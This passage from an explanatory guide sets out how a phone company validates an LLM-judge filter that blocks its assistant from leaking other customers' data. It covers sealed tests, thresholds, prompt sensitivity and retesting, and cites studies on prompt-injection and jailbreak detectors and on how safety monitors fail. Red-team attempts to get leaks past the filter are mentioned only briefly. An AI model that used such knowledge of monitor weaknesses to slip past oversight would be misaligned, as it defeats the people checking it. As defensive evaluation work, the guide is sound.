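| Regression suite | 20 hand-written cases | Catching known faults that return |
| Sealed representative set | 200 bad and 2,000 acceptable responses | Deciding whether the filter meets the requirement |
| Matched pairs | 60 pairs | Checking that the verdict depends on whose data it is |
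| Hard set | All attempts by three testers to get a leak past the filter | Finding faults to repair |

The acceptable responses come from real traffic, with no more than one from any conversation. Real leaks are too rare to fill the other half, so staff make most of the bad cases by giving the assistant a real question with the wrong customer's record, which imitates the fault behind most earlier leaks. They replace the personal details in both groups with invented ones, because invented details in the bad cases alone would be a surface cue. The measured miss rate will apply to leaks of this kind and may be too low for leaks whose cause nobody has thought of.

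An employee outside the filter team keeps the sealed set and a reserve set of the same size. The hard set has no pass mark, because the requirement covers accidental leaks by the assistant. If the company also wanted to promise protection against customers who deliberately try to extract data, it would need a separate claim.

The regression suite and the sealed set do different jobs, and software engineers have long made the same distinction. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates debug testing, which looks for faults so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which runs a program on the mix of inputs it will meet in use. Only operational testing gives a sound estimate of reliability. Debug testing may find more faults, but some would rarely have caused a failure in use, so removing them barely improves the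 program.

A regression suite is a form of debug testing. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It expects a system to pass nearly all its regression tests, so any drop in the score is a sign that something has broken. In Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, the team responsible for an incident in use writes a permanent test for it, and every such incident gets one. The suite runs on a schedule and after any change to the system's configuration.

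The phone company's suite has ten leaks based on customers' complaints and ten ordinary replies. The developers know all 20 cases and will keep repairing the filter until it gets them right, so any filter they release will score perfectly, whether its true miss rate is 1% or 30%. The suite is still worth running because it takes seconds and can stop an old fault from reaching customers again.

### The keyword rule and the judge

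The company has two candidates. One is a keyword rule that blocks any response containing a home address, a private phone number, an email address or a phrase such as "card ending". The other is a judge, a language model that reads the policy, the customer's account details and the response, then scores from 0 to 100 how likely the response is to be bad. For a first comparison, the developers block every response the judge scores above 50.

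| Test | Keyword rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases right, out of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Items right in the matched pairs, out of 120 | 60 | 108 |
| Pairs with both items right, out of 60 | 0 | 49 |

The rule scores higher than the judge on the hand-written cases because every leak there contains an address, a number or a listed phrase, and the ordinary replies, written for questions about opening hours and prices, contain none of these. The judge missed one leak and blocked one harmless reply. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, these two disagreements would be no evidence of a difference, since McNemar's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.5.

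The matched pairs reverse the ranking, with the judge now ahead of the keyword rule. Each pair uses the same response twice and changes only the signed-in customer. "Your SIM card is on its way to 14 Mill Lane" is acceptable if the customer lives there and bad if someone else does. The keyword rule doesn't use the account details, so it has to give both items the same verdict. It blocks all 120 items and is right on half. The judge gets both items right in 49 pairs, one item right in ten pairs and neither in the last, for 108 correct verdicts (2 × 49 + 10). There are 49 pairs that only the judge gets fully right and none that only the rule does, so chance can't explain the difference.

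The keyword rule fails the requirement. Of the 7,000 acceptable development responses, 1,540 quote the customer's own details, and the rule blocks all of them. Its false-alarm rate is 22%, which would send about 22,000 harmless responses a week to the human agents. Rejecting the rule does not require the sealed set.

The pairs can't show whether the judge meets the requirement, because they contain only 60 acceptable items, about a tenth of the minimum, and are deliberately harder than ordinary traffic. But 12 errors in 120 items are a reason to improve the judge before testing it. The developers read the errors and revise the prompt until the judge passes all 20 regression cases.

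### Setting the blocking threshold

A threshold of 50 has no particular justification. For a detector of prompt injections, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025, *PromptShield*) instead first chose the false-alarm rates that a product might tolerate, then looked for the thresholds that would produce them.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% |
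| 0.05% | 47.5% |

The detector missed a third of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, despite a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998. Default thresholds can be far from useful settings. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's PromptGuard raised false alarms on 2.9% of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced that to about 1%, but also cut the share of attacks caught from 22.8% to 12.8%.

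Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data, and say they should have used validation data. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore the targets they fitted the thresholds to, and the same thresholds might give higher rates on new prompts. However, their validation set would have been too small for the strictest targets. It had about 1,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmless, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would amount to half a prompt.

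The phone company has reserved 6,000 of its acceptable development responses for this step, and nobody used them to write the judge's prompt. It aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because a filter at exactly 0.5% would have only a 3% chance of passing the sealed test. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply a standard method for choosing such a threshold. If *n* acceptable cases are set aside and the filter blocks only responses that score above all but *k* of them, the chance of blocking a new acceptable response is at most

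(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

With *n* = 6,000 and *k* = 5, this is 6/6,001, just under 0.1%. The developers therefore set the threshold at the sixth-highest of the 6,000 scores, which is 88. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of 6,000 scores, so it doesn't replace the sealed test. The guarantee also requires new responses to come from the same mix as the old ones, and the developers to finalize the judge before they collect its scores.

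A threshold is hard to set when the scores take few distinct values. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and its answers took only 11 distinct values. A threshold chosen on validation emails for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a 4.0% rate on test emails. Their method lowered this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a worse case, a filter that reasons before its verdict and gives a score of zero or one 99.8% of the time. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

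Bista and colleagues found that averaging three GPT-4o runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. The share of bad emails caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, at almost the same false-alarm rate. The phone company's judge therefore scores each response three times and uses the average.

The development cases also have to resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model whose internal signals the detector used. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the average share of attacks caught on one model fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which showed that results at the earlier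 threshold had overstated the detector's performance.

A perfect calibration result does not prevent this. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold produced no false alarms for either of two models on 192 calibration cases. On another 192 cases with new request templates and source formats, it produced 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for the other.

### Fixing the judge's configuration

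Settings other than the threshold can also change a judge's verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) measured the effect of the wording of the judge's prompt. Six chatbots each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts, producing 28,812 verdicts.

Half of the prompts had the judge assess a response claim by claim, and half had it assess the response as a whole. Within each half, three prompts gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert and three gave it no role. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways, and all 12 prompts defined harm in the same way.

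The measured share of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, within one of the four combinations, moved it by up to 20.1 points. Across the six chatbots, the average range was 13.4 points, and rewording alone could produce 10.8 of those. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. The order of the chatbots also changed: in 84% of random resamples of the requests, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out safer depended on the prompt.

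Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful share moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. The shared definition of harm was specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition suits instructions for a crime, but it hardly helps a judge decide how closely a chatbot may paraphrase a song. A filter with a precise policy may therefore be less sensitive to wording than these headline figures suggest. The study also used one judge for its main results and had no human labels, so it can't identify the most accurate prompt.

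It is also unclear which words mattered. One of the three versions was usually the strictest, and Zhang points to its description of the judge as a seasoned specialist. But that version was also stricter for most of the chatbots when it gave the judge no role, so the description can't be the whole explanation. Developers can't safely assume that rewording a prompt is harmless.

A developer who could choose among those 12 prompts after seeing the results could report the same responses as 13% harmful or 38% harmful. The prompt, exact model version and all settings should therefore be final before the sealed test. They should also be published in full with the results, because readers can't interpret or repeat the measurement without them. If publishing the prompt would help people get past the filter, the company can show it to an independent auditor instead.

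The settings include what happens when the judge's answer is unreadable. In Zhang's study, 4.6% of the verdicts were not in the required format, and the main analysis left them out. A filter in use has to block or pass every response. If it blocked 4.6% of them for this reason alone, its false-alarm rate would be about nine times the phone company's limit, and if it passed them, leaks could get through. The company's filter runs the judge once more and blocks the response if the second answer is also unreadable. Any harmless response blocked this way counts as a false alarm.

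Even at a temperature of zero, some verdicts change between identical runs, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, so the phone company will run the sealed test five times without showing the developers anything between runs. The first run decides whether the filter passes, and the other four show how often its verdicts change.

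### The sealed test and the decision

At the new threshold, the judge misses eight of the 400 bad development cases, or 2%. If that were its true miss rate, it would have a 63% chance of staying within the limit of four misses in 200. Its miss rate on the sealed test is higher than 2%.

| Test | Misses out of 200 | Miss rate could be as high as | False alarms out of 2,000 | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
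|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, sealed set | 7 | 6.5% | 3 | 0.39% |
| Revised judge, reserve set | 2 | 3.1% | 4 | 0.46% |

With seven misses, the measured miss rate is 3.5%, but the result doesn't show that the true rate is below 5%, so the filter fails. Adding bad cases until the upper bound dropped below 5% would give even a poor filter many chances to pass, so the company keeps to its rule and doesn't release the filter.

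The developers then read the seven missed leaks, so the sealed set now counts as development data. Five of the leaks reveal details about a previous owner of the customer's phone number, whom the judge had treated as part of the account. The developers add a sentence about previous owners to the prompt and put two of these leaks into the regression suite. Because the judge has changed, they score the 6,000 reserved responses again and set a new threshold.

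On the reserve set, the revised judge has two misses and four false alarms. This meets both requirements, so the company releases it. A filter with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of meeting the limit on misses in any one test, so two attempts give it about a 5% chance. Ten attempts would give it a 23% chance, and a company that reported only its last test would be hiding that increase.

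### What the validation report contains

Official guidance on reporting is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models, and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, followed in July with a best-practice document on automated evaluations. Both deal with evaluations of AI models in general. The phone company's report on its filter contains

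- the claim, the policy and the pass rule, with the date on which the company fixed them;
- the labelling rules, the number of annotators and their agreement before discussion;
- the source, dates and size of each set, and how staff made the bad cases;
- the full prompt, the model version, the temperature, the number of scores per response, the threshold and the treatment of unreadable verdicts;
- the counts of misses and false alarms, with their upper bounds, for all cases and for each subgroup with its own claim;
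- the results of the keyword rule, as a baseline, and the share of the judge's verdicts that changed over five runs;
- the number of matched pairs with both items right, and the average time the three testers needed to get a leak past the filter;
- every sealed test, including the one that the judge failed;
- the uses that the claim doesn't cover, such as Spanish conversations and deliberate attempts to extract data.

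The counts matter because readers can calculate their own bounds from "two misses out of 200" but not from "99% accurate".

### When to test again

A new version of the judge's model needs a new test even if the provider calls it an improvement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it studied changed how severely the judges marked essays. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in a series showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Keeping the old threshold is also risky. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) tested six models for deciding when an assistant should offer help, and the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold between them.

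An update can also break a judge in a way that is easy to miss. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. After one update, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. They propose an audit of about 200 calls on cases of known quality to check whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, whether the order of the cases has changed, and whether all the scores have moved up or down together. The phone company could use such an audit to reject a bad update quickly, but an update that passes still needs a new threshold and a sealed test.

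The filter may also need retesting when only the assistant has changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) kept the judges fixed and compared their errors on different AI agents. On code, the judges accepted a larger share of failed fixes from stronger agents. Correcting a new agent's score with error rates measured on its predecessor raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, one judge ranked two agents in the wrong order, despite a nine-point gap, because it penalized a habit that did not affect the result.

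Rerunning the filter on the old sealed set would not reveal this problem, because that set contains the old assistant's responses. The company has to collect and label responses from the new assistant. The table gives the company's full list of events.

| Event | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| The filter's prompt or settings change | Regression suite, threshold and a fresh sealed test |
| The provider updates or retires the judge's model | The 200-call audit, then all of the above |
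| The assistant's model, prompt or access to records changes | New responses and labels, threshold and a sealed test |
| The privacy policy changes | Labelling rules and labels, then a sealed test |
| The company adds a language or a product | A separate claim with its own cases |
| A customer receives somebody else's data | A new regression case, and a search for similar leaks |

### Checks after release

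If staff read only the blocked responses, the company could measure false alarms but not misses. Suppose one response in 2,000 contains a leak, which makes 50 a week. At the rates measured on the reserve set, the filter blocks about 250 responses a week, roughly 50 of them leaks, and misses one leak every two weeks. Staff can read all 250 blocked responses to estimate the filter's precision. They also read 300 randomly chosen passed responses a week, mixed in with the blocked ones so that they don't know which ones the filter blocked.

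The random sample will almost never contain the one leak that got through. If staff read 15,600 passed responses over a year and found no leaks, they could say that fewer than about one in 5,200 contained a leak, which still allows up to 19 leaks a week. Even if the filter stopped catching anything, a week's sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of the 50 leaks, although the sudden lack of blocked responses would reveal the failure much sooner.

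The company therefore adds two checks. Staff read another 200 responses that passed with scores just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. Every month they also make 59 new leaks with the current assistant and run them through a copy of the filter that no customer sees. If it catches them all, its miss rate on leaks of that kind is still below 5%. The company still needs the random sample because the made-up leaks cover only the causes that staff know about, and a leak with an unfamiliar cause may get a very low score.
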